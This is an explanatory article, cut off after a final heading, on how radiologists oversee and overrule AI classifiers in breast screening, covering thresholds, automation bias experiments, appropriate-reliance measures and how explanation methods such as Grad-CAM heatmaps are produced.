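# Human oversight of AI image classifiers in medicine: explanations, overruling and responsibility

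## What does an image classifier tell a clinician, and where can the clinician overrule it?

An image classifier is a model that assigns a medical image, or a region of one, to a category or scores how suspicious it looks. Developers train these models on large collections of images with known diagnoses, and hospitals now use them on mammograms, chest X-rays, skin photographs and other images. Usually the classifier serves as clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. The clinician can overrule the classifier by deciding against its output, and most rules for medical AI assume that clinicians will do so when the output is wrong. Human oversight is a broader term for all the arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can disregard, correct or stop it.

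What a clinician can correct depends on what the screen shows and when. Breast screening is a good example because researchers have studied it at large scale and it ends in a simple decision about whether to call the woman back for more tests.

### One mammogram, from image to report

In the German screening programme a radiographer takes four X-ray images of each woman, two per breast. Two radiologists read them independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague at a consensus conference. If the finding still looks suspicious after that discussion, the programme recalls the woman for further imaging and perhaps a biopsy. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when radiologists at 12 German sites could add a commercial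 classifier, Vara MG, to this routine.

Vara's models learned from more than two million mammogram images, with labels from radiologists' reports, marked-up findings and biopsy results. For a new examination, the software scores each image and combines the scores with any earlier mammograms the woman has had to produce a number between 0 (least suspicious) and 1 (most suspicious). The radiologist sees only the result of comparing that number with a threshold. Vara uses two models, each with its own threshold. One, tuned to miss few cancers, tags roughly 60% of examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. The other, tuned to raise few false alarms, picks out the most suspicious 1.5%. The remaining examinations carry no message.

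When a mammogram belongs to that 1.5%, the radiologist at first sees only the images. If the radiologist then enters a normal reading, an alert marks the suspicious region, and the radiologist has to accept or reject it before finishing the report. With a mammogram tagged "normal", however, the radiologist sees the tag before looking at the images. The median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged examinations and 30 seconds for those without any message. The tagged images are presumably easier, so the shorter time need not mean carelessness, but it leaves little time to disagree with the tag.

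Other products display more, such as a numerical score for each region or a heatmap, a colour overlay on the parts of the image that most influenced the output. Neither gives a reason in words. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes installing Google's mammography classifier at two London screening services, where the national computer system required an "assessment reason" for every recall, which the classifier could not provide.

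### Where the threshold sits

Three measures describe how well a classifier performs at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it labels positive. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it labels negative. Positive predictive value is the share of people labeled positive who have the disease, and it is the measure that matters to a clinician looking at a flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

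A small change in a classifier's cut-off can have large effects. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) tested the classifier Transpara on 257,671 Danish mammograms. Transpara scores each examination from 0 to 10 and has no built-in cut-off for working as an independent reader, so the researchers tried two. Raising the cut-off from 9.57 to 9.71 reduced the share of cancers caught from 63.7% to 58.6%, while the share of flags that were cancer rose from 12.6% to 17.4%. The share of women flagged fell from 4.0% to 2.7%, a difference of more than 3,000 examinations.

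A threshold can also become outdated. Kelly and colleagues set theirs using mammograms from about 2016. In 2023, the same threshold flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3% respectively. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the flag rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The deployment was silent, so these outputs did not affect any patient's care. In live use, a flag would have meant something different in the fourth week than in the first, and the radiologist could not have seen the change from the image.

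### Ten thousand women

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women at screening, 60 have breast cancer, which is close to the 6.2 per 1,000 that Eisemann and colleagues report. The hypothetical classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 54 | 497 | 551 |
| AI clears | 6 | 9,443 | 9,449 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

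The positive predictive value is 54 in 551, or just under 10%. A radiologist who rejected every flag without looking would therefore be right about nine times in ten, but would dismiss all 54 cancers that the AI had found. On its own, the share of correct rejections is a poor measure of the quality of oversight.

The all-clears pose the opposite problem, because errors are so rare that it is hard to stay alert for them. Six of 9,449 are wrong, about 1 in 1,575. A radiologist who reads a hundred cleared mammograms a day would meet a wrong one roughly every three working weeks, with nothing to distinguish it from the others. Yet Elhakim and colleagues found a notable number of cancers that the first radiologist had caught and the AI had missed, as well as the reverse.

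The figures in the example are somewhat generous. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled nine studies and found a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%, though they warn that the studies used quite different rules to set their thresholds. With those values, the AI would flag about 800 women, 44 of them with cancer, and about 1 all-clear in 575 would be wrong. Measured sensitivity also depends heavily on which cancers a study counts. Google's classifier had a sensitivity of 91.3% for cancers found by screening, but 54.1% when Kelly and colleagues also counted those found over the following 39 months.

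How much a clinician should trust a result depends on the prevalence of the disease as well as on the classifier. In a clinic where 600 women in 10,000 have cancer, more than half of the flags from the system with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity are right, and 1 all-clear in 150 is wrong. A radiologist who dismissed flags there as readily as in screening would dismiss far too many.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system does not flag. In the example, a radiologist with this bias might recall some of the 497 healthy women because of the mark, despite what the image shows, or miss the six unflagged cancers. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, 2026) illustrates the second kind of error with a radiologist who, in a busy session, looks quickly at a mammogram without AI marks, signs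 it off and misses a small mass with spiky edges. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, here dismissing any of the 54 true flags. Appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Nobody can tell on the day which of these has occurred. Eisemann and colleagues could not yet say whether the alerts their radiologists rejected were false alarms or missed cancers, and expected to need two to three years of follow-up to find out.

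### History: computer-aided detection

Software was marking mammograms for radiologists long before deep learning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first system for computer-aided detection (CAD) in 1998. These programs looked for image features that their designers had specified by hand, and marked where they found them. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (2009) says the FDA's rules required radiologists to interpret the images before they saw the marks. According to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, fewer than 5% of practices adopted CAD at first, and adoption rose because Medicare, the US public insurer, paid extra for its use. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, at a cost of over $400 million a year, as *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*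 (2018) reports.

The early results looked good. In one study the number of cancers found rose by 19.5% while recalls went from 6.5% to 7.7%, and a large British trial found that one radiologist with CAD did about as well as two without. CAD did worse in ordinary American practice. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* cites work by Fenton and colleagues in which CAD lowered radiologists' overall accuracy, and a later study, from 2011, in which it increased recalls without any gain in sensitivity. The likely explanation, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*, is the number of false marks, between one and two per case. Among 10,000 women with 60 cancers, that makes at least 10,000 false marks, or more than 160 for every cancer. In the study that found 19.5% more cancers, radiologists rejected 97.4% of all marks. Rejecting so many marks,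 mostly rightly, is poor preparation for noticing the rare one that deserves attention. Newer classifiers flag far less often, but most of their flags are still false. *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence* (Abu Abeelh and Abuabeileh, 2025) cites a study of a current system in which 89% of the marks were false positives.

### Where the AI enters the reading

Overruling the AI means either rejecting a finding it flagged or reporting one it missed. Whether a clinician can do either depends on when the AI's output arrives.

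The German alert appears only after the radiologist has read the images and called them normal, so it can only add a suspicion. The radiologist overrules it by dismissing it and keeping the first judgement. Eisemann and colleagues argue that showing the alert after the first read limits automation bias. They acknowledge that the "normal" tag may exploit the same bias, because radiologists may be less ready to recall a woman whose examination carries it. To overrule the tag, the radiologist has to find something in an image that the software has already tagged as normal.

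AI can also display its marks and scores while the clinician reads the image. In the reader study *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* (2022), radiologists could check the AI's suspicion score before entering their own grade on BI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer. Radiologists can overrule the AI in both ways without any special step, by giving a marked region a low grade or by describing an unmarked one. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, the recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging, treat AI as an optional aid whose findings radiologists may accept or overrule without explaining this in the report. This is convenient for the radiologist, but someone who reads the report later may be unable to tell whether the radiologist considered and rejected a mark or never noticed it.

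In another design, the AI replaces one of the two readers. This was the most common design among the 13 studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026). An AI score above the threshold counts as a call to recall, and when the radiologist and the AI disagree, a second radiologist or a consensus meeting decides. The remaining reader can still report a cancer that the AI missed, but only the arbitrators can reject a flag. This gives them more work. In a simulation by Kelly and colleagues, human reads before arbitration fell by 46% and arbitration reads rose by 60%. A Swedish variant kept both radiologists and added the AI as a third reader. Any examination the AI scored above a set level went to the consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had picked it (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, 2026).

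Some designs leave out the arbitration. Sossavi and colleagues describe an "either-positive" rule, under which the programme recalls a woman if the AI or the single radiologist calls her images abnormal. Nobody can reject a flag under such a rule. In a simulation on patients from a Munich centre it produced recalls of up to 25.5%, against 13.4% for the radiologists' usual double reading. (Both figures are unusually high, owing to the centre's patients.)

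AI can instead act as triage and decide how many people read each examination. In the Swedish MASAI trial, for example, one radiologist read examinations with a risk score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. A lone reader can still disagree with a low score by recalling the woman, but has no say in whether a second radiologist, who might see something the first missed, also reads the examination. Stricter versions leave some examinations with no human reader. In a Danish simulation that Sossavi and colleagues include, Lauritzen and colleagues classed every examination with a score below 5 as normal and recalled every woman with a score above 9.989, so radiologists read only those in between. The AI's output was final for the low scores, and for the high scores it stood at least until the recalled woman reached the clinic.

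No radiologist, then, checks the mammograms that the AI clears. A Spanish trial of 31,301 women tested such a rule prospectively. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI strategy classed scores of 1 to 7 as normal without any radiologist's review and sent the rest to two radiologists with AI support. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists had about two-thirds fewer examinations to read, while cancers detected and women recalled each rose by about 15%. Every woman in the trial also had an ordinary double reading, so radiologists saw every mammogram, but in routine use they would not see most of them.

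Eisemann and colleagues modelled the same step for Germany. If nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal", the estimated gain in cancer detection over ordinary reading would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7%. But radiologists in the AI group had found 20 cancers in examinations with that tag, and nobody could have found them under the modelled rule. Clinicians can't overrule the classifier on images they never see, so oversight has to move to the threshold itself, e.g. through checks on how many women the AI flags and on the cancers found between screening rounds. Even this is difficult. Kelly and colleagues describe drift in the classifier's performance as hard to detect at the London services because the mix of cases varied so much from week to week.

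## What happens to a clinician's reading when the AI is wrong?

Researchers test how often clinicians catch a classifier's errors by showing them images with AI output known to be wrong, and comparing their answers with those they give after correct output or without AI. Most of these experiments use mammograms. They are small, and the AI errs far more often than it would in a clinic, but they consistently show that wrong output changes what many clinicians report.

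### Wrong grades from a simulated AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They suggested the right category for each of the first ten mammograms, giving the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the suggestions for the next 40, 12 were wrong. Screenshots in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, an article by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), show that the interface also had a heatmap that could be turned off.

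| Radiologists | Correct grades after a right suggestion | Correct grades after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, the inexperienced radiologists graded two or three correctly on average, and the very experienced ones five or six.

These gaps probably overstate the harm, because they compare mammograms that came with wrong advice to mammograms that came with right advice, which presumably helped. The figures don't show how the same radiologists would have graded the 12 mammograms on their own. A wrong BI-RADS grade also isn't always a wrong decision, since neighbouring grades can lead to the same next step. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, adds that the readings had no consequences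 for any patient and that real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

Sánchez also describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels, so physicians' susceptibility to wrong advice may have little to do with whether they think it comes from an AI.

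### Cancers that the AI does not mark

The radiologists in the simulated experiment always had a suggestion to accept or reject. But when an AI misses a cancer, it flags nothing where the cancer is, so the radiologist has no suggestion to examine. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested both situations at the University of Nottingham with a real product, Lunit, in *Automation bias in action*.

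Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with marks from an AI, Lunit, on the screen. Lunit scores each suspicious region up to 100, and in this experiment it displayed every region that scored 10 or more. Pathology results or three years of follow-up established which women had cancer. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. Lunit had missed the cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14. It was right about the other 32, which were 26 cancers and 6 normal mammograms.

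On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

By contrast, readers wrongly recalled fewer women when they could see the AI's false marks. On the 14 cases where Lunit had marked something harmless, median specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, a normal mammogram on which Lunit had placed three marks, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the AI, and two did so with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured readers who had already noticed the same areas. The median reader got 11 of the 14 cases wrong without the AI, so the images must have looked suspicious even without the marks, which left little room for false marks to increase wrong recalls.

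Both changes, more missed cancers and fewer false alarms, are what we would expect if readers recalled less often. The unaided round always came first, so readers may have grown more reluctant to recall by the second round for reasons unrelated to the AI's errors. If half of the readers had started with the AI, the researchers could have separated the two influences. The presence of an AI might also make readers less inclined to recall in general. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes another test set with a high share of cancers, in which AI support lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by 28%.

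The eye tracking is some evidence against a purely general shift. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the full paper by Taib and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, which reports that the readers' visual search changed only in the cases where the AI was wrong. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without. That is about one pause fewer in 30 seconds, a small difference next to the fall from ten cancers found to five or six. A radiologist can miss a cancer by never looking at it, by looking too briefly to recognise it, or by looking long enough and deciding that it is harmless. The small change in fixations suggests that some of the extra misses were of the last two kinds.

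Accounts of a second eye-tracking result conflict. Individual fixations were slightly shorter with AI (0.54 seconds, against 0.56 without it). AuntMinnie reports this for the missed cancers, but the meeting abstract reports it for the false marks, as does the paper, which Hall quotes as describing a "quicker, more superficial review" of those marks. The shorter fixations were therefore on the false marks, while the missed cancers were fixated on less often.

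Taib and colleagues want vendors to concentrate on missing fewer cancers when they set thresholds, since readers can dismiss false marks. They also want vendors to avoid adding marks, because median reading time was 25 seconds for cases without marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. These goals conflict for any given classifier, so meeting both would require a better one.

### How AI can help on average and still do harm

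In a rather similar experiment a year earlier, radiologists performed better with AI. For *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) had 12 breast-screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, both with and without an AI that Hall (2025) identifies as Transpara. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a reader's ratings separate cancers from healthy cases across all thresholds; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mean AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant. Reading time barely changed.

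The radiologists' eye movements fit both this result and the one from Nottingham. With AI, they looked at the cancer for longer (5.4 seconds against 4.4), and their fixations covered less of the breast (9.5% of its area against 11.1%). This saves effort when the AI has marked the right place, but it takes attention away from a cancer in unmarked tissue. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggests that a low AI score reassured radiologists and let them move faster through clearly normal cases. A case with a cancer that the AI misses can also get a low score.

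Another difference between the two experiments is that Gommers and colleagues averaged over all their cases, whether the AI was right or wrong, while the Nottingham figures cover only the cases where it was wrong. The hypothetical group of 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer and 54 of those flagged by the AI, shows roughly how the gains and losses might balance. If radiologists find 71% of the six unflagged cancers alone but 39% with AI, they miss about two more cancers with AI. To offset that loss, they would have to find just under 4 percentage points more of the 54 flagged cancers with AI than alone. The AI in the Nottingham test set had missed 14 of 40 cancers, and at that rate the gain on the flagged cancers would have to be about 17 points.

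An AI can therefore increase the number of cancers found while leaving the women whose cancers it misses worse off than they would be with an unaided radiologist. An overall average does not show the harm to these women. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane compares the Nottingham result with another *Radiology* study, published a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. He accepts both results and argues that evaluators should test the clinician and the model together.

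Double reading may have the same problem. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares second readings that followed an AI's first reading with those that followed a radiologist's. The second reading raised sensitivity from 83.6% to 85.2% when the AI had read first, and from 84.3% to 90.7% when a radiologist had. The second readers may have searched less carefully after the AI, or the AI may have missed cancers that they also found hard to see.

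### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a clinician can overrule an AI, because accuracy also rises when a clinician simply follows a good one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures, devised by Schemmer and colleagues, that separate the ability to overrule wrong advice from the ability to follow good advice. The person first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer.

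*Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which a person switches to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which a person keeps the right answer when their first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong. The best possible score on each is 1. Neither measure counts cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or would have given that answer anyway.

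Suppose a radiologist sorts 100 images into normal and suspicious, then sees the AI's answers, which differ from hers on 18 images. The AI is right about 10 of these, and she changes 7 of those answers, so her relative AI reliance is 0.70. She was right about the other 8 but keeps only 2 of those answers, so her relative self-reliance is 0.25, which means she is poor at overruling the AI when it is wrong.

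If 78 of the 82 shared answers are correct, the radiologist gets 86 images right alone, the AI gets 88, and the radiologist with the AI gets 87. The AI's advice corrects seven of her errors and introduces six new ones. If she had kept her answer on six of the eight images that only she had right, she would have reached 91, so the combination can do better than either alone when she overrules the AI well.

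Neither measure means much by itself, because a clinician who always ignores the AI scores a perfect 1 on relative self-reliance and 0 on relative AI reliance, and one who always follows it scores the reverse.

The Nottingham experiment comes close to measuring relative self-reliance, except that readers gave their two answers six weeks apart. Of every ten AI-missed cancers that the median reader had found alone, they found at most five or six again when reading with AI. The share would be lower if they found any of these cancers only in the second round.

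### When the AI's errors all point one way

Low relative AI reliance is a sign of under-reliance. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this tendency algorithmic aversion and describes it as the opposite of automation bias. Von Felten and colleagues produced under-reliance in an experiment by changing the kind of mistake an AI made while keeping its error rate the same.

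The study's 46 participants were lay people who had to decide from lists of symptoms, without images, whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each worked with two AI models. The researchers had trained one on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases, which made the second model suggest dengue far too often. They showed participants 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model, so that both appeared equally accurate.

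With the balanced model, average relative AI reliance was 0.55 and relative self-reliance was 0.58. With the model that favoured dengue, they were 0.12 and 0.75. Participants apparently noticed a problem with this model and largely stopped taking its advice, including the half that was correct. Their higher self-reliance score came mostly from ignoring the AI, so it is a poor measure of their skill at picking out its errors.

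Although participants distrusted the faulty model's individual suggestions, its overall pattern still influenced them. Over the trials with this model, they chose dengue more and more often in their first answers, before they had seen any advice on that patient.

A screening classifier's errors are very one-sided too. In the example of 10,000 women, 497 of its 503 errors are false alarms. Radiologists may respond as these participants did and discount the true flags along with the false ones. The comparison is uncertain, because trained radiologists may separate true from false flags far better than lay people separate true from false diagnoses of dengue, and few hospitals would keep an AI that was wrong half the time.

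### Experience

Experience helps protect readers against false AI marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers at three levels of experience looked for aneurysms, bulges in the wall of an artery, on brain scans. For scans on which the AI had marked a harmless feature, each experience group made 30 readings with AI and 30 without. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false mark on the screen. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

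Dratsch and colleagues found a similar difference by experience when their simulated AI suggested too high a category. Inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0 on the study's bias scale, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2. But the very experienced group still gave the correct grade less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. In a later experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

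Experience seems to protect readers much less when the AI misses a cancer. The Nottingham readers, who had read mammograms for a median of 14 years, coped well with false marks but found little more than half as many of the missed cancers as they had when reading without the AI. The radiologist Paola Clauser points out this contrast in an editorial that Hall quotes. It probably arises because an expert can judge a mark by looking at one spot. Without a mark, the expert has to search the entire image to check the AI's work, which is the effort the AI was supposed to save.

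The clinicians who are worst at rejecting false advice may also gain the most from good advice. In a study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, AI raised sensitivity from 55.4% to 64.1% among senior residents and from 56.9% to 61.6% among junior residents. Consultants' sensitivity rose from 68.5% to 70.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital that gives AI only to its experts would lose much of the benefit, but if it gives AI mainly to trainees, the main users would be the clinicians AI can most easily mislead.

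*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports residents' own reasons for changing their assessments after seeing the AI's output. They sometimes changed a grade because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only how confident they felt, trust in the AI was the main reason. Confidence gained this way is a problem for oversight because the resident has learned nothing new from the image.

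### Who decides that the AI was wrong?

All of these measures depend on knowing the right answer. A biopsy or several years of follow-up can usually supply it for a mammogram, but for many other images the right answer is itself someone's reading. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much the results can depend on whose reading the researchers use.

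Researchers asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to label 50 knee X-rays as showing osteoarthritis or not, once with and once without an AI. Developers sometimes use such lay annotators to produce training data cheaply. In the AI session, each student first gave an answer alone, then saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and a heatmap before deciding. The researchers picked the images so that the AI agreed with the labels in the public database for 35 of the 50.

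Measured against the database's labels, AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. The researchers then had one radiologist and two radiology residents regrade the same 50 X-rays, and this panel considered 23 of them too uncertain to grade. On the other 27, AI raised accuracy from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that was not significant in the main analysis. Most of the original gain came from the 23 uncertain images, where students who had seen the AI's answer changed 116 answers to match the database label and 26 away from it. The AI had been trained on labels from the same database, so on these images it may mainly have steered students towards the database's conventions.

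The kind of mistake the students made also depended on how the researchers scored the uncertain images. When the researchers left those images out, every case of over-reliance involved a student accepting an AI answer that missed disease. When they counted the images as healthy, most cases involved a student accepting a false alarm.

The two measures of reliance would have changed less. If every changed answer moved towards the AI's, the published counts imply a relative AI reliance of about 0.27 under the database labels and 0.28 under the panel's, and a relative self-reliance of about 0.86 and 0.83 respectively. Under either set of labels, the students rarely gave up a right answer or corrected a wrong one. They had given their own answers before they saw the AI's, which may have made them less willing to change them. They were also untrained teenagers, so their results are a poor guide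 to how radiologists would respond.

The panel's labels are not clearly better than the database's. Its three members agreed only slightly on the full grading scale, and they tended to give higher grades than the database did. Baltay and colleagues therefore claim only that the conclusions depend on which of the two expert standards is used, and do not say which standard is right. The same caution applies, to a lesser degree, to the simulated-AI experiment with mammograms, because a BI-RADS grade is a judgement about an image, and no biopsy can confirm that a finding deserved a 3 rather than a 4.

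### From the test set to the screening room

Researchers load their test sets with cancers and AI errors because a set with natural frequencies would be impractically large. In the example of 10,000 women, the AI misses six cancers. At that rate, each reader would have to read more than 23,000 mammograms to encounter 14 misses, the number in the Nottingham set.

Readers in a test, however, behave differently from readers in a clinic. Two thirds of the women in the Nottingham set had cancer, compared with about 6 in 1,000 at an ordinary screening, and radiologists who see cancer constantly are quicker to suspect it. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reading a cancer-rich set without AI had markedly higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the original screening assessments of the same women. The 71% that the Nottingham readers scored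 alone is therefore probably higher than they would score on such cancers in daily work. If so, a missing mark would have less room to lower their score in daily work.

Frequent AI errors could instead lead these experiments to understate over-reliance. Lunit was wrong about 28 of the 60 Nottingham cases, and readers who notice errors at that rate may become warier than they would be of a system that is nearly always right. The Nottingham readers also had little practice with AI. Clauser expects that radiologists who are used to an AI performing well may overlook a change in its performance after an update to its software or to the mammography machine. A reader study with 60 cases and a few weeks between rounds cannot reproduce months of working with a reliable AI, which may lead to more over-reliance than these experiments have measured.

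## What do AI explanations of an image show?

A radiologist who suspects that a classifier is wrong has the image, the output and sometimes an explanation. Most explanations shown to clinicians are local, meaning they concern one output and point to features of that image. A global explanation describes how the system decides in general, for example by comparison with typical cases. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, also distinguishes between models that people can understand directly and "black boxes", which need a second method to explain their output post hoc.

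### Six kinds of explanation

Suppose a classifier labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia" and a heatmap colours the lower right lung. The heatmap shows the radiologist which region influenced the label most, according to the method used to make it, but not what in that region mattered. It could have been the white patch in the lung, the edge of the heart next to it, or a texture that the X-ray machine produced.

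A box with a score is easier to check because it marks a definite area. But the box is often itself a prediction by the model, so it can be wrong in the same way as the label, and it doesn't explain why the score is 87 rather than 30. Findings that the model misses get no box. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 33 physicians and medical students rated how understandable different displays were on a scale from 1 to 5. Boxes averaged 3.67, no explanation 3.24, and heatmaps 2.73.

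Software can also retrieve similar past cases with known diagnoses. The radiologist can then judge whether the confirmed pneumonias look like the current image, but cannot tell which features the model used to match them. It may have matched them because the images came from the same scanner.

Some models first score named visual concepts, such as the spiky edge of a breast mass, and then combine the scores into a diagnosis. A radiologist can then reject a single score, for example because the edge looks smooth. It remains uncertain whether the "spiky edge" score measures what radiologists mean by the term, and whether the diagnosis depended on that score.

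Written rationales are the format most familiar to radiologists, who write reports themselves. Wagner and Schlippe's participants rated a written report as more complete than a heatmap (3.24 against 2.03), and rated a box together with a report the most understandable combination (4.18). But the text may be written by a different process from the one that chose the label. In one sample printed in their paper, the AI diagnosis is "atelectasis", a partial collapse of the lung, but the report below it describes a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and never mentions atelectasis. Half the diagnoses in the survey were deliberately wrong, so the mismatch may be intentional, but it illustrates how a report can fail to support the label it accompanies.

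An uncertainty estimate indicates how likely a model is to be wrong, but usually not why. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims to explain the uncertainty. In the paper's example, a model that uses a questionnaire and health records wrongly predicts lung cancer in a 71-year-old man, with an uncertainty of 0.916. The method attributes 0.48 of this to the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw the breakdown said that one had to know how much the man smoked, not just whether he did. The breakdown gives a clinician something to find out, which the total alone does not. Uncertainty estimates do not help, however, when a model is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low.

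### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced what became one of the most common ways of drawing heatmaps. The method works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of pattern detectors. Each detector in the last layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the detector found its pattern. The rest of the network turns the feature maps into a score for each class, such as "pneumonia".

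Grad-CAM first computes how much the class score would change if each number in a feature map rose slightly. This is the gradient. The average gradient over the whole grid is the map's weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the class score, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. A positive weight means that the pattern raises the score for pneumonia, and a negative weight means that it lowers the score. The heatmap is the weighted sum of all the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

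L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

A simple example is a network with only two feature maps, each a two-by-two grid. Map A is 4 in the top-left cell and 0 elsewhere, and its weight is 0.5. Map B is 5 in the bottom-right cell and 0 elsewhere, and its weight is −0.2.

| Cell | Map A × 0.5 | Map B × −0.2 | Sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
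| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The radiologist sees one warm spot at top left. The heatmap doesn't show that something at bottom right counted against pneumonia. If map B had been high at top left instead, the heatmap would show 2 − 1 = 1 there, and the radiologist could not tell conflicting evidence from a single weak sign.

Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because, in a photograph of a cat and a dog, whatever lowers the score for "cat" probably belongs to the dog. But a clinician who is thinking of overruling an AI's diagnosis may need to see the evidence against it. The same paper describes how to recover this evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients. This changes the weights to −0.5 and 0.2, and the resulting map is 1 at bottom right and 0 everywhere else. A product could display both maps.

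The display also loses detail in other ways. The grid had 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. On a chest X-ray 42 cm high, each cell would be 3 cm high, but the software smooths the cells into patches of colour that look more precise. If the software rescales every heatmap so that its highest value is bright red, a peak of 0.02 will look as convincing as a peak of 2.

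### Does the heatmap show what the model used?

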